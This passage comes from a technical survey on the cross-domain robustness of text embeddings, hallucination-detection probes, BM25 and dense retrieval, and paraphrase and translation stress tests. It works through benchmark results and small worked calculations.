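Suppose the best method leads the runner-up by more than a point of macro F1 in 1,000 of the 2,550 pairs, and embeddings are the best method in 850 of those. FractionBest is then 85%, even though embeddings were clearly ahead in only a third of all pairs. The measure leaves out pairs where the lead is a point or less, and ignores the size of larger leads. It also doesn't measure how much accuracy drops in another state, because the best method may only have lost less accuracy than the others.

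Embeddings had a FractionBest of 85% for income, 78% for change of address and 45% for insurance. After the researchers trained the head further on 32 labeled examples from the target state, the figures rose to 86%, 86% and 56%. The first set of results also used target labels, because the researchers had chosen settings such as the number of training rounds with 32 other examples. For address and insurance, training on half of the 64 examples was clearly better than using all of them to choose settings, but for income it made little difference.

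The extra training helped most where concept shift was strongest. The researchers split each pair's loss into parts due to covariate shift and concept shift, then ranked the pairs by the concept-shift part. For insurance, training on the 32 examples raised macro F1 by an average of 1.2 points over all pairs, but by 5.4 points over the 500 pairs with the most concept shift. On those 500, the retrained head beat XGBoost, a popular version of gradient-boosted trees, by 2.2 points.

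The head's errors may explain this. Where similar people have similar labels in both states, the head has already learned the pattern from the 20,000 source records, and 32 more add little. But if one state offers public insurance to people whom another excludes, the head makes the same error for all of them, and a few labels can correct many predictions at once.

It is less clear why 32 examples are enough for a network with 4,096 inputs. Zeng and colleagues conjecture that the encoder's general knowledge makes the link between embedding and answer vary less from state to state than the link between raw columns and answer, which leaves less to learn. They didn't test this directly, but they did try giving the head more information by adding an embedding of Wikipedia's text on each state's economy. After retraining, this raised the insurance score by an average of 1.4 points but made the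 predictions about addresses worse.

### Heads that give everyone the same answer

A classifier can also look robust because it ignores its input. For *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) trained classifier heads on embeddings of California's income records, produced by Zeng and colleagues' encoder and three others. Many of the heads gave the same answer for every person, a failure the researchers call model collapse.

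The worst case they describe in detail used Zeng and colleagues' encoder and a training method meant to protect the worst-served examples. They tried 203 combinations of settings, and 125 of the heads collapsed, or very nearly did, in both California and Puerto Rico. None of the 203 collapsed when trained on the original columns. Of 96 ordinary small neural networks, the kind of head Zeng and colleagues used, 34 collapsed in both places.

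To see what this does to a robustness score, take a head that always answers "under $50,000". Its accuracy equals the share of people who earn less than that, and its macro F1 follows from the same share. The table compares it with a working head that uses Zeng and colleagues' best settings:

| | California | Puerto Rico | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed head, accuracy | 62.0% | 89.4% | +27.4 points |
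| Working head, accuracy | 81.9% | 90.1% | +8.2 points |
| Collapsed head, macro F1 | 0.38 | 0.47 | +0.09 |
| Working head, macro F1 | 0.81 | 0.57 | −0.24 |

The collapsed head has a negative source drop on both measures, so it is the more robust of the two by that standard. Accuracy in Puerto Rico is nearly the same for both heads because so few people there earn more than $50,000. The problem shows in the macro F1 score itself rather than in its change, because a head that never predicts one of two classes can't score above 0.5. Anyone who reports a small drop should therefore also report the scores and how often the head predicts each class.

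Collapse can also distort forecasts of target accuracy. Researchers sometimes plot many models' source accuracy against their target accuracy and, if the points lie close to a line, use that line to predict how another model will do in the target domain. Every collapsed head lands on the same point, here 62.0% and 89.4%, and this dense cluster can make a line fit well even if the working heads show no pattern. Mattioli and colleagues found that collapsed heads were the reason the line fit better for embeddings than for the original columns in the example with 203 settings.

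None of this overturns Zeng and colleagues' results, because their best settings didn't produce a collapsed head on their own encoder's embeddings. They were also unlikely to select a collapsed head, since they chose settings by macro F1 on examples split evenly between the two classes, where a constant answer scores only 0.33. Poor tuning may partly explain the collapses. The seven network settings that collapsed with all four encoders all used the highest of the four learning rates tested. A rate that suits the nine columns of the income table may be too high for an embedding of 4,096 numbers.

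But the choice of encoder matters. With the same settings, macro F1 in Puerto Rico ranged from 0.56 to 0.70 across the four encoders. When Mattioli and colleagues gave a working head embeddings from an encoder it had not been trained on, its performance collapsed in most of the tests. An operator who replaces an encoder should expect to retrain every head that used the old one.

Scores this low also occur with ordinary text. In *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, Tran, Lahni and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier head on consumer reviews and tested it on 93 items of financial news. It scored only 0.31, less than the 0.38 it would have scored by calling every item positive.

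### Classifiers that read a model's internal activations

A similar problem affects classifiers built to detect when a language model is hallucinating, or giving a false answer as if it were true. These classifiers use internal activations, the intermediate numbers that a language model computes while it reads a question and writes an answer, rather than sentence embeddings, which are an encoder's finished output. A model produces far more activations than an embedding has numbers, and nobody trains them to be comparable between texts. Results on activations therefore don't carry over directly to embeddings, but researchers run the same test on both. They train a small classifier on a fixed model's numbers, then test it in another domain.

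Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons were enough to predict hallucinations, and that the method generalized well. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested this on five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of six domains. They measured each neuron's contribution by multiplying its activation by the size of its output weights. They then trained a classifier to pick out a small set of neurons that distinguished wrong answers from right ones.

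Their measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen hallucination than to a randomly chosen correct answer. A perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A collapsed classifier, which gives every answer the same score, also has an AUROC of 0.5, even on an unbalanced test set where its accuracy can be high.

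Within a domain, the average AUROC was 0.783, and across domains it was 0.563. Given one hallucination and one correct answer, a detector ranked them correctly about 78 times in 100 at home and 56 times elsewhere. Vaddi and Vaddi describe this as a loss of about 28%, but they count from zero. Counting from 0.5, where guessing starts, the detectors lost 78% of their advantage. These are the averages over the five models:

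| Trained on | General knowledge | Law | Finance | Science | Morality | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General knowledge** | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| **Law** | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| **Finance** | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| **Science** | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| **Morality** | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
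| **Code** | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

A detector trained on general knowledge has a source drop of 0.351 on code, the largest in its row. But its target drop there is only 0.075, because even a detector trained on code reaches just 0.585. On law, the general-knowledge detector has a smaller source drop, 0.279, but a larger target drop, 0.214. Collecting legal examples would therefore help much more than collecting code examples.

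Law and science transferred to each other best, perhaps because both involve applying rules to facts. Some transfers were worse than guessing. In one model, a detector trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions, so it usually scored correct answers higher than incorrect ones. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as a sign that the same neurons can play opposite roles in different domains. However, that detector was barely better than chance on code itself, and some test groups had as few as 26 answers.

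The six domains differ in task as well as subject. The finance task is to identify the sentiment of a sentence, the law task is to choose the holding that fits a case, and the code task is to decide whether a program has a security flaw. The average loss of 0.220 therefore combines the effects of changing the subject and changing the task, and the study can't separate the two.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) offers a possible explanation for such losses. A linear classifier sorts answers by how far they lie along one direction in the space of activations. For most pairs of tasks, the directions that separated true from false answers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, meaning they were more than 60 degrees apart. The closer the angle is to 90 degrees, the less well an answer's position along one direction predicts its position along the other. Classifiers transferred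 only between tasks whose directions were close. In a similar result, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) confirmed that small sets of neurons can predict hallucinations, but its method selected no neuron on all three of its question-answering datasets.

Other studies found milder losses. In *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026), detectors trained on one question-answering dataset scored 5–16 points below in-domain detectors on two others. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested detectors across two sets of Arabic questions. For four of six models, a detector trained on the first set did better on the second than one trained on the second. With Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the AUROC was 0.718 against 0.570, a target drop of −0.148. The researchers think the second set was too ambiguous to learn from, much like the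 graduate-level math problems. In the other direction, the detectors for all six models did worse than their in-domain baselines.

Both of these studies changed the dataset but kept the task, which may explain much of the difference from Vaddi and Vaddi's results. Training on several varied datasets together may also help. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) calls transfer between datasets an open problem, but cites work in which such training improved it.

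## Search over unfamiliar document collections

A search system can work without a source domain, unlike a classifier head, which always has one because it needs labeled examples. BM25, a word-matching method, needs no training, so researchers use it as the baseline for embedding search on unfamiliar text.

### How BM25 works

For each query word that occurs in a document, BM25 adds this amount to the document's score:

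IDF × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, and L is the document's length divided by the average length. The constant k₁ limits how much repetition helps, and b sets the penalty for length. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is a weight for rarity:

IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

N is the number of documents in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word.

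Take the employee who searches for "reset Quelbrix password". Suppose the company has 10,000 pages, of which 10 contain "Quelbrix", 500 contain "reset" and 1,000 contain "password". The three words then have weights of 6.9, 3.0 and 2.3. If each matching word occurs once, and k₁ and b have the common values 0.9 and 0.4, three of the pages score as follows:

| Page | Length | Matching words | Score |
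|---|---|---|---|
| Quelbrix account page (right) | Average | Quelbrix | 6.9 |
| Quelbrix release notes | Twice average | Quelbrix | 5.8 |
| Canteen password page | Average | reset, password | 5.3 |

The right page wins with a single matching word, whereas the encoder that lost the product's name put the canteen page first.

BM25 weights each word by its rarity in the collection being searched and uses no data from other domains, so a product name coined last week gets a high weight at once. According to tianpan.co, two drugs can get neighboring embeddings merely because their names share pieces, but BM25 treats the names as different words. BM25 is unusually strong on long documents, which contain many distinctive names and events, according to the hakari-bench leaderboard.

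The method's weakness is that it can't match synonyms, so it gives "cancel my order" and "stop this purchase" a score of zero.

### BEIR and the early defeats of embedding search

Developers trained many early search encoders on MS MARCO, a set of web search queries with 8.8 million passages, and then tested them on other queries from the same set. BEIR, a harder benchmark from 2021, combines 18 search datasets from fields such as biomedicine, finance, law and science (Cirillo, Desiato and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval*). Testing is zero-shot, meaning the models get no training on these datasets. Encoders that had beaten BM25 in their own domain often lost to it on BEIR.

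In *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, Velev and Spitz (2026) reran several of these encoders alongside newer ones on the 14 public BEIR datasets. The table gives MRR@10 for MS MARCO and average nDCG@10 for BEIR, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Retriever | MS MARCO | BEIR |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.185 | 0.427 |
| ANCE (early encoder) | 0.275 | 0.399 |
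| coCondenser (early encoder) | 0.340 | 0.399 |
| SimLM (early encoder) | 0.342 | 0.335 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.317 | 0.560 |
| SPLADE-v3 | 0.403 | 0.508 |
| GTE (large v1.5) | 0.361 | 0.587 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.389 | 0.612 |

The three early encoders all beat BM25 on MS MARCO but lose to it on BEIR. SimLM also beats EmbeddingGemma on MS MARCO but scores far lower on BEIR, so a good score in the source domain is weak evidence of good scores in other domains. DPR, whose training data included questions from the Natural Questions dataset, beats BM25 on that dataset by 0.465 to 0.305 but loses on the other 13.

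Newer models have mostly overtaken BM25. Of the 25 embedding models in the evaluation, 19 have a higher BEIR average than BM25, and NV-Embed-v2 beats it on 13 of the 14 datasets. The exception is Touché, a collection of debate arguments, where BM25 still ranks first of all the retrievers. This may be because encoders tend to score short documents too highly, as Fayyaz and colleagues found, but Touché has only 49 queries, which makes the result less reliable. The newer models' lead may also be overstated, because current models' training data now includes BEIR, according to hamel.dev's *Beyond Naive RAG*.

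### Thirty-three retrievers on seven datasets

Velev and Spitz tested 33 retrievers without tuning them, because they wanted to know what a user would get from each model's public files and documentation. Besides MS MARCO and BEIR, they used two small sets of queries over the MS MARCO passages (TREC-DL 2019 and 2020), a set of questions from StackExchange forums (LoTTE), and two datasets that test whether a retriever follows instructions about what counts as relevant.

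NV-Embed-v2, an encoder that Nvidia built from a language model with 7 billion parameters, came first on four of the seven datasets: both TREC-DL sets, BEIR and LoTTE. GritLM, another encoder of the same size, came first on the two instruction datasets. SPLADE-v3, which doesn't use ordinary embeddings, came first on MS MARCO.

SPLADE combines the word index of BM25 with a trained model. The model reads a text and gives a weight to every entry in its tokenizer's vocabulary. Most weights are zero, but the model can give weight to words that the text doesn't contain. With invented weights, the two phrases that BM25 could not match might look like this:

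| | cancel | order | stop | purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cancel my order" | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| "Stop this purchase" | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Product | 1.40 | 0.75 | 1.08 | 1.28 |

The score is the sum of the products, 4.51. A name like "Quelbrix" still breaks into pieces, but each piece keeps its own entry instead of being averaged with the others. But the added words come from training, so they may fit an unfamiliar field less well.

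Velev and Spitz's claim that SPLADE-v3 rivals NV-Embed-v2 at much lower latency holds on the three datasets built from MS MARCO. On BEIR, SPLADE-v3 trails by about 0.10, and on LoTTE it puts a relevant passage in the top five for 70% of queries, compared with 88% for NV-Embed-v2. On TREC-DL 2019, SPLADE-v3 took 126 milliseconds per query and NV-Embed-v2 took 1,292. These times include loading the index, averaged over only 43 queries, so the gap is probably smaller in a system that is already running. On BEIR, with many more queries, NV-Embed-v2 took 159 milliseconds per query. GTE, a much smaller encoder, took 37 and scored only 0.025 lower.

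A model may work well on a new collection and still score below its published results. In Velev and Spitz's tests, NV-Embed-v2's average score on BEIR was 0.027 lower than its developers reported, and the average for another encoder, KaLM-Embedding, was 0.09 lower. Velev and Spitz suspect that the prompts, the short instructions given to these encoders along with the query, caused the gap. They used one general prompt throughout, while the developers had written prompts to suit each dataset. A company with an unfamiliar collection would have to write and test its own prompts.

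They also compared the queries each retriever handled worst, defined as the 10% on which the first relevant document ranked lowest. For each pair of retrievers, they calculated overlap by dividing the number of queries in both sets by the number in at least one. On MS MARCO, the general-purpose and instruction-tuned encoders had overlaps of about 0.5 with one another, so any two shared about two-thirds of their hardest queries. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.05. SPLADE-v3's failures were fairly similar to those of most encoders, despite its word-based design.

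The researchers therefore advise combining retrievers whose measured failures differ, because fusing two similar encoders adds little. However, low overlap in failures is not enough by itself. DPR, SimCSE and SPARTA had overlaps of only about 0.1 with most other retrievers, but they were the three worst on MS MARCO. They were probably failing on queries that were easy for the others.

Another approach is to rewrite the query. HyDE has a language model write a hypothetical answer, then searches for documents whose embeddings are close to that answer's. This raised the BEIR average of the encoder Contriever from 0.464 to 0.498. Adding a generated passage to the query helped BM25 about as much, raising its average from 0.427 to 0.462.

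### Legal, financial, medical and technical collections

Averages over BEIR hide large differences between fields. These are Velev and Spitz's nDCG@10 scores on five of its collections:

| Collection | BM25 | SPLADE-v3 | GTE | NV-Embed-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid research (TREC-COVID) | 0.595 | 0.733 | 0.772 | 0.839 |
| Nutrition and medicine (NFCorpus) | 0.322 | 0.363 | 0.370 | 0.445 |
| Financial questions (FiQA) | 0.236 | 0.381 | 0.608 | 0.649 |
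| Mostly technical forums (CQADupStack) | 0.302 | 0.345 | 0.423 | 0.489 |
| Debate arguments (Touché) | 0.442 | 0.310 | 0.216 | 0.362 |

NV-Embed-v2 scores nearly three times as high as BM25 on financial questions but only about 40% higher on the two medical collections. GTE ranks second on the BEIR average but last on debate arguments.

Model rankings also change on specialist benchmarks. *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)* (Butler, Butler and Malec, 2025) tested 21 models on ten English-language legal datasets. Google's Gemini Embedding ranked first on MTEB, a general benchmark, but seventh on MLEB, while Voyage 3.5 ranked 23rd on MTEB and third on MLEB. Some of the difference may be due to language rather than law, because the MTEB ranking covers many languages. But rankings also varied between kinds of legal text, with Gemini Embedding second on regulatory documents and ninth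 on contracts.

Kanon 2 Embedder, a legal model from Isaacus, ranked first on MLEB with 86.0 points, against 85.7 for the runner-up. Isaacus also produced the benchmark. The model's advantage depends heavily on the test. It scored only 7 points higher than OpenAI's Text Embedding 3 Large on MLEB, but in *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) its retrieval accuracy was 86%, compared with 52% for the OpenAI model. On Canadian case law, *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) found that Kanon 2 did slightly worse than general-purpose encoders.

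Premasiri and Ranasinghe (2026), in *UK-PRBENCH*, also found only a small benefit from specialization. They took paragraphs from UK judgments, replaced the case citations with placeholders, and tested whether encoders could find the cited paragraph among 8,739 candidates. The best legal model and a general one of similar size, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, both ranked the cited paragraph first for 40% of queries. The legal model did better further down the list, ranking the cited paragraph in the top 50 for 81% of queries. These figures may understate how useful the results are, since an uncited paragraph can state the same rule.

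*FinMTEB* (Tang and Yang, 2025) compared 15 models on 64 financial datasets and found only a limited correlation between general benchmark scores and results on financial tasks. Models adapted to finance consistently outperformed their general counterparts. Simple word counts beat embeddings at judging whether two financial texts were similar in meaning, although that is a different task from search.

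*Embedding Models*, a page by Sarı that the consultancy AIMultiple updated in October 2026, reports a test of more recent models. It covers 25 models and 200 questions on finance, legal contracts, technical support and medicine. Voyage 4 Large led with an nDCG@10 of 0.851, ahead of Cohere Embed 5 Pro at 0.850. With 200 questions, a change in one question's result can move the average by up to 0.005, so the order of these two is not meaningful. The gaps between generations are much larger. In Sarı's separate ranking of 11 open-weight models on collections of the same total size, nine older models scored between 0.57 and 0.63, and two newer ones scored 0.70 and 0.74.

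General rankings can help a buyer rule out old or weak models, but they are a poor guide to which leading model will do best on a particular collection.

### When the index misses a good match

All these errors arise because the encoder places the right document too far from the query. In a large collection, the search software can also miss a document that is close enough.

Comparing a query with millions of embeddings one by one is slow, so large systems use approximate nearest-neighbor search. Two kinds of index, IVF and HNSW, let the system skip most of the collection. IVF, which is common, sorts the document embeddings into groups, and the system checks only the groups nearest to the query. HNSW links each embedding to some of its neighbors, and the system follows the links toward the query.

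*VecDBLens* (2026) separates encoder errors from index errors by running an exact search on the same embeddings. Suppose the exact search finds the right passage for 80 of 100 queries and the index finds it for 74. The encoder then caused 20 misses and the index caused six. A more thorough index could recover only those six.

Developers usually build the index from document embeddings alone, although queries often occupy a different region of the vector space. This is partly because queries are shorter than documents. Some encoders also process the two in different modes, which moves their embeddings apart, as Cirillo and colleagues describe. *VIBE* (Jääsaari, Hyvönen and colleagues, 2025) explains why this makes searching harder. When a query lies among the documents, its nearest neighbors tend to be close together, so an index can find them in a few groups. The documents nearest to a distant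 query may be far from one another, so the index must check more groups to find the same share of them.

This mismatch can occur even on familiar subjects. In *Alleviating Performance Degradation Caused by Out-of-Distribution Issues in Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft measured it for two encoders on MS MARCO. They used the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which in its simplest form is the squared distance between the average query embedding and the average document embedding:

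MMD² = |mean(q) − mean(d)|²

If the averages were (2, 1) and (5, 5), the squared distance between them would be 3² + 4² = 25. The researchers also calculated a score for each query, and real queries scored significantly higher than embeddings drawn from the documents. To reach the same recall, both IVF and HNSW indexes had to examine many more candidates for the real queries.

Contrastive training may worsen the mismatch between query and passage embeddings. The average distance between queries and their matching passages rose during training for both encoders. This evidence is not conclusive, because the distance can also grow when embeddings spread out while their averages stay the same.

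Bao and colleagues also offer a proof that training must widen the gap, but it contains a mistake. If the encoder does not yet distinguish a matching passage from four others, each of the five has a weight of 1/5. The four others push the query away with a total force of 4/5. The proof gives the matching passage a pull of 1/5, but differentiating the loss gives 1 − 1/5, or 4/5. Push and pull therefore cancel on average, which removes the steady drift that the proof relies on.

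Their remedy doesn't depend on the proof. They add a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = contrastive loss + λ × average squared distance between the query and the passages in its batch

The average includes non-matching passages, so the penalty draws queries toward the documents in general. With λ at 0.01, search improved for all five indexes tested. At equal recall, it was up to 2.6 times as fast with one encoder and up to 4.1 times as fast with the other. But with λ at 0.1, results were worse than without the penalty, because queries and documents became too hard to distinguish. The tests used two standard question sets, MS MARCO and Natural Questions, so they don't show whether the penalty helps on specialist collections.

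An operator who can't retrain the encoder can change the index instead. *OOD-DiskANN* (2022) was an early attempt to adapt an index to queries that differ from the documents. Such designs may not be necessary for text. Jääsaari and colleagues compared 22 index programs, and on their one text-search dataset with mismatched queries, the best general-purpose indexes were faster than the specialized ones. They suggest the general-purpose indexes may be faster partly because their software is more mature. For a collection of a few thousand passages, an operator can use exact search, as Cirillo and colleagues did.

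### Combining word matches with embeddings

Hybrid search runs BM25 and embedding search on the same query and merges the results. Adding up the scores doesn't work well without rescaling, because cosine similarity never exceeds 1 while a BM25 score can be 6.9 or 30. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only the ranks:

RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (k + rank of d)

The sum runs over the lists that contain document d, and k is a constant, usually 60. *Why Vector Search Alone Isn't Enough* (Chauhan, 2026) describes an internal company search tool that merges BM25 and embedding results this way.

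Suppose BM25 ranks the account page first, the release notes second and the canteen page third for the query "reset Quelbrix password". The embedding search ranks the canteen page first, the account page second and a general password policy third.

| Page | BM25 rank | Embedding rank | Calculation | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quelbrix account page (right) | 1 | 2 | 1/61 + 1/62 | 0.0325 |
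| Canteen password page | 3 | 1 | 1/63 + 1/61 | 0.0323 |
| Quelbrix release notes | 2 | – | 1/62 | 0.0161 |
| Password policy | – | 3 | 1/63 | 0.0159 |

The right page comes first by a narrow margin. The two pages that appear in both lists score about twice as high as the others, and with k set to 60, the exact ranks make little difference.

Reciprocal rank fusion can rank the right page too low when only one method finds it. Suppose each list has 100 results, and BM25 ranks the right page first for a part number, but the embedding list omits it. With k at 60, the page's fused score is 1/61, or 0.0164. A page that ranks 61st in both lists scores 2/121, or 0.0165, and so places higher. With k at 1, the right page would score 1/2 and the other page only 2/62, or 0.03. A smaller k helps keep answers that one method ranks first near the top, but it also gives more weight to that method's mistakes.

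Equal weighting is also questionable when one method is much weaker. On the financial questions, BM25 scored 0.236 and NV-Embed-v2 0.649, so merging their lists equally could give worse results than NV-Embed-v2 alone. Velev and Spitz didn't test hybrid systems, and the differences they found between retrievers' failures show only that merging might help. An operator would need to compare the merged list with each original list on queries from the new collection.

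Many systems then reorder the merged results with a cross-encoder, a model that reads the query and a document together. According to Shah and colleagues, cross-encoders capture details that single embeddings often lose, such as negation and exact matches, but are too slow to run on every document. Reordering therefore helps only if the first search has found the right document. On MS MARCO, BM25's top 1,000 results contained 86% of the relevant passages, compared with 99% for NV-Embed-v2.

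## Tests that change the wording, length or language of a text

Rewrite tests check whether an encoder treats texts alike when they mean the same thing. For example, a customer who writes "I'd like to call off my purchase" wants the same help page as one who writes "cancel my order". The tester rewrites the texts in a dataset with known right answers, keeping their meaning, and scores the encoder on both versions. The right answers stay the same, so any drop in score should come from how the encoder responds to the new form of the text.

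A change of domain, such as moving from product reviews to contracts, brings a new subject, new terms and often a harder task, so a drop from the source-domain score is hard to interpret. A rewrite test keeps the subject and the right answers fixed, and it needs no new labels. But an encoder can do well on rewritten product reviews even if it represents the contract meaning of "consideration" poorly.

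An earlier definition of embedding stability, from Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea's *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018), is the share of a word's ten nearest neighbors that two embedding spaces have in common. They trained word2vec, an early method that gives each word one fixed vector, three times on the same *New York Times* arts articles, changing only the random starting point. For the word "international", the three pairs of models shared three, four and five of the ten neighbors, an average stability of 40%. Stability was higher between spaces from the same domain than between spaces from different domains. Because the measure does not compare the neighbors with correct answers, a word can have 100% stability even when its neighbors are wrong.

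### From synonym swaps to paraphrases

*SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025) altered three English datasets by fixed rules, such as replacing words with synonyms. It also tested whether similarity scores agree with human judgment. For example, if people prefer one of two summaries of a text, that summary should have the higher similarity score with the original.

Fixed rules produce a limited range of changes. *PTEB* (Frank and Afli, 2025) instead uses a language model to write new paraphrases each time the test runs, so developers can't train on the exact texts. Frank and Afli used 20 datasets covering 25 languages and repeated the test six times.

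Nine of the datasets consist of English sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. The score is 100 times the Spearman correlation between the encoder's similarities and the human ratings, so it depends only on the rank order of the pairs.

| Encoder | Original | Paraphrased | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingGemma | 69.3 | 67.6 | −1.7 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 81.5 | 78.8 | −2.7 |
| all-MPNet | 80.4 | 75.4 | −5.0 |
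| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 84.9 | 79.9 | −5.0 |
| MXBAI-Large | 84.4 | 79.3 | −5.1 |

The average drop was 3.9 points. EmbeddingGemma lost the least but had the lowest score before and after, so a small drop is not by itself a reason to choose an encoder. Small models did not lose more than large ones. The 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding lost 4.2 points, less than the 8-billion-parameter version. The dataset mattered more, with average scores falling 10.5 points on one and rising 0.5 on another, whose texts average 461 words.

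### Eight rewrites on three axes

HTEB, which Frank and Afli released in May 2026, extends this approach from paraphrases to eight kinds of rewrite. Google's Gemma 3, a language model with 27 billion parameters, generates them all. The table shows its rewrites of "A man is singing and playing a guitar."

| Axis | Rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Paraphrase | "Someone is performing music by both vocalizing and strumming a guitar." |
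| Wording | Translate and translate back | "A man sings and plays guitar." |
| Wording | Change of style | "An individual is vocalizing musical notes", and so on |
| Length | Expand | A paragraph on the singer's voice, mood and possible audience |
| Length | Summarize | "Man sings with guitar." |
| Length | Expand, then summarize | "A musician sings and plays guitar, sharing stories through sound", and so on |
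| Language | Translate all texts into one language | "Ein Mann singt und spielt Gitarre." |
| Language | Translate each text into a random language | German for this sentence, Spanish for the one it is compared with |

In search datasets, only the queries change, because in practice users' requests vary more than the documents do.

Frank and Afli tested 16 open-weight encoders on 32 datasets. They ran eleven encoders on the 19 English datasets and nine on the 13 multilingual ones, which cover 42 languages, with four encoders in both groups. The overall result is the average of the three axes, over three runs.

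| | English data | Multilingual data |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 69.7 | 61.6 |
| Change in wording | −4.1 | −2.4 |
| Change in length | −5.0 | −2.9 |
| Change in language | −16.1 | −0.8 |
| **Average of the three axes** | **−8.4** | **−2.0** |
| Average without language | −4.6 | −2.7 |

These scores combine different measures, such as accuracy for classification and nDCG@10 for search, so a point does not mean the same thing on every dataset.

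Nearly two-thirds of the drop on the English data comes from translation, and encoders built for English lost the most. all-MPNet lost 30.8 points on the language axis, compared with 5.2 for F2LLM-v2-4B, a multilingual encoder. Frank and Afli point out that a company that handles only English text can ignore this axis. On the multilingual data, translation did little harm on average. One reason may be that Gemma translated into Spanish, French, German, Turkish or Arabic, so a news headline in Zulu could become easier for an encoder to process.

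Even without translation, the four encoders tested on both datasets lost more on English data (4.4 points) than on multilingual data (2.3 points). The datasets differ in more than language, but multilingual encoders also lost more on one English dataset (7.7 points) than on its German translation (6.1 points).

The available evidence doesn't support another possible explanation for a larger drop, that models had trained on the original English texts. Frank and Afli used MTEB's records of each model's training datasets and found that the English drop averaged 8.4 points where training included the dataset and 8.8 where it didn't. Those records cover only known overlap, though.

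### What happened to the rankings

NV-Embed-v2, the strongest encoder in Velev and Spitz's comparison, fell from first place on the original English texts to fourth on the rewritten ones. These are the scores of six of the eleven encoders:

| Encoder | Original | Wording | Length | Language | Overall after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Embed-v2 | 73.3 | 69.3 | 67.0 | 61.8 | 66.0 |
| F2LLM-v2-4B | 73.0 | 68.4 | 66.9 | 67.8 | 67.7 |
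| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 72.8 | 68.1 | 66.6 | 67.1 | 67.3 |
| Jina v5 Small | 71.5 | 67.6 | 65.8 | 66.1 | 66.5 |
| all-MPNet | 67.1 | 62.8 | 62.6 | 36.3 | 53.9 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 63.2 | 59.9 | 62.5 | 54.2 | 58.9 |

NV-Embed-v2 fell only because of its score on the language axis. It still has the highest score of all eleven encoders on both wording and length, so these results give a buyer with only English text no reason to prefer the three encoders that overtook it.

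The results support Frank and Afli's argument against a single robustness score mainly when the language changes. When the wording changed, all eleven encoders lost between 3.3 and 4.7 points, so they barely differed. When the length changed, ten lost between 4.5 and 6.4 points. Llama-Nemotron-8B lost only 0.7, but it had the lowest original score.

The order of the encoders changed more within single datasets. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, averaged 0.74 for changes in wording, 0.62 for length and 0.37 for language. If there are no ties, that means about 87%, 81% and 69% of pairs of encoders kept their order. Repeated runs of the same kind of rewrite agreed much more closely, so chance differences between runs don't explain most of the changes in order.

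In three families of encoders, the larger models scored higher on both the original and the rewritten English texts, but the gap between the two scores stayed at around five points in most cases. Larger size helped mainly with translated text.

Training may matter more than size when a text is translated. Gong (2026) compared the embeddings of English words with those of their Chinese translations. LaBSE, which Google trained on pairs of translated sentences, placed translations closer together than multilingual BERT did, although both have the same basic design. Encoders built from large language models fell in between, and increasing their size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters made little difference. The study used 952 isolated words, so it is weak evidence about whole texts.

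### Whether the rewrites keep the meaning

A lower score on a rewritten text shows a weakness in the encoder only if the right answer is still the same. To check this, Frank and Afli had three people rate 100 English texts for each of the eight kinds of rewrite. They rated fluency and quality, defined as how well the rewrite made the intended change while keeping the meaning, for a total of 4,800 ratings. Quality averaged 4.09 out of 5. Every kind of rewrite scored above the researchers' minimum of 3, and the lowest, expanding and then summarizing, scored 3.83.

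These ratings don't settle the question, because they concern one text at a time. Expansion got the highest quality score, 4.36, but the raters judged only whether the core meaning survived. In the guitar example, Gemma's expansion puts the singer in a city square, busking for coins. Its expansion of the comparison sentence, "A man is playing a guitar", puts that man beside a sunlit window. The original sentences differ only in the singing, but the expanded ones describe different scenes, so an encoder may be right to place them further apart. HTEB still compares the encoder's output with the rating given to the original pair.

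A smaller study tested this more directly. Raters scored the similarity of 50 sentence pairs from 0 to 5, before and after rewriting:

| Rewrite | Average before | Average after | Average difference per pair | Pairs within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 2.36 | 2.28 | 0.65 | 88% |
| Expand, then summarize | 2.81 | 2.75 | 0.41 | 96% |
| Translate | 2.49 | 2.39 | 0.45 | 90% |

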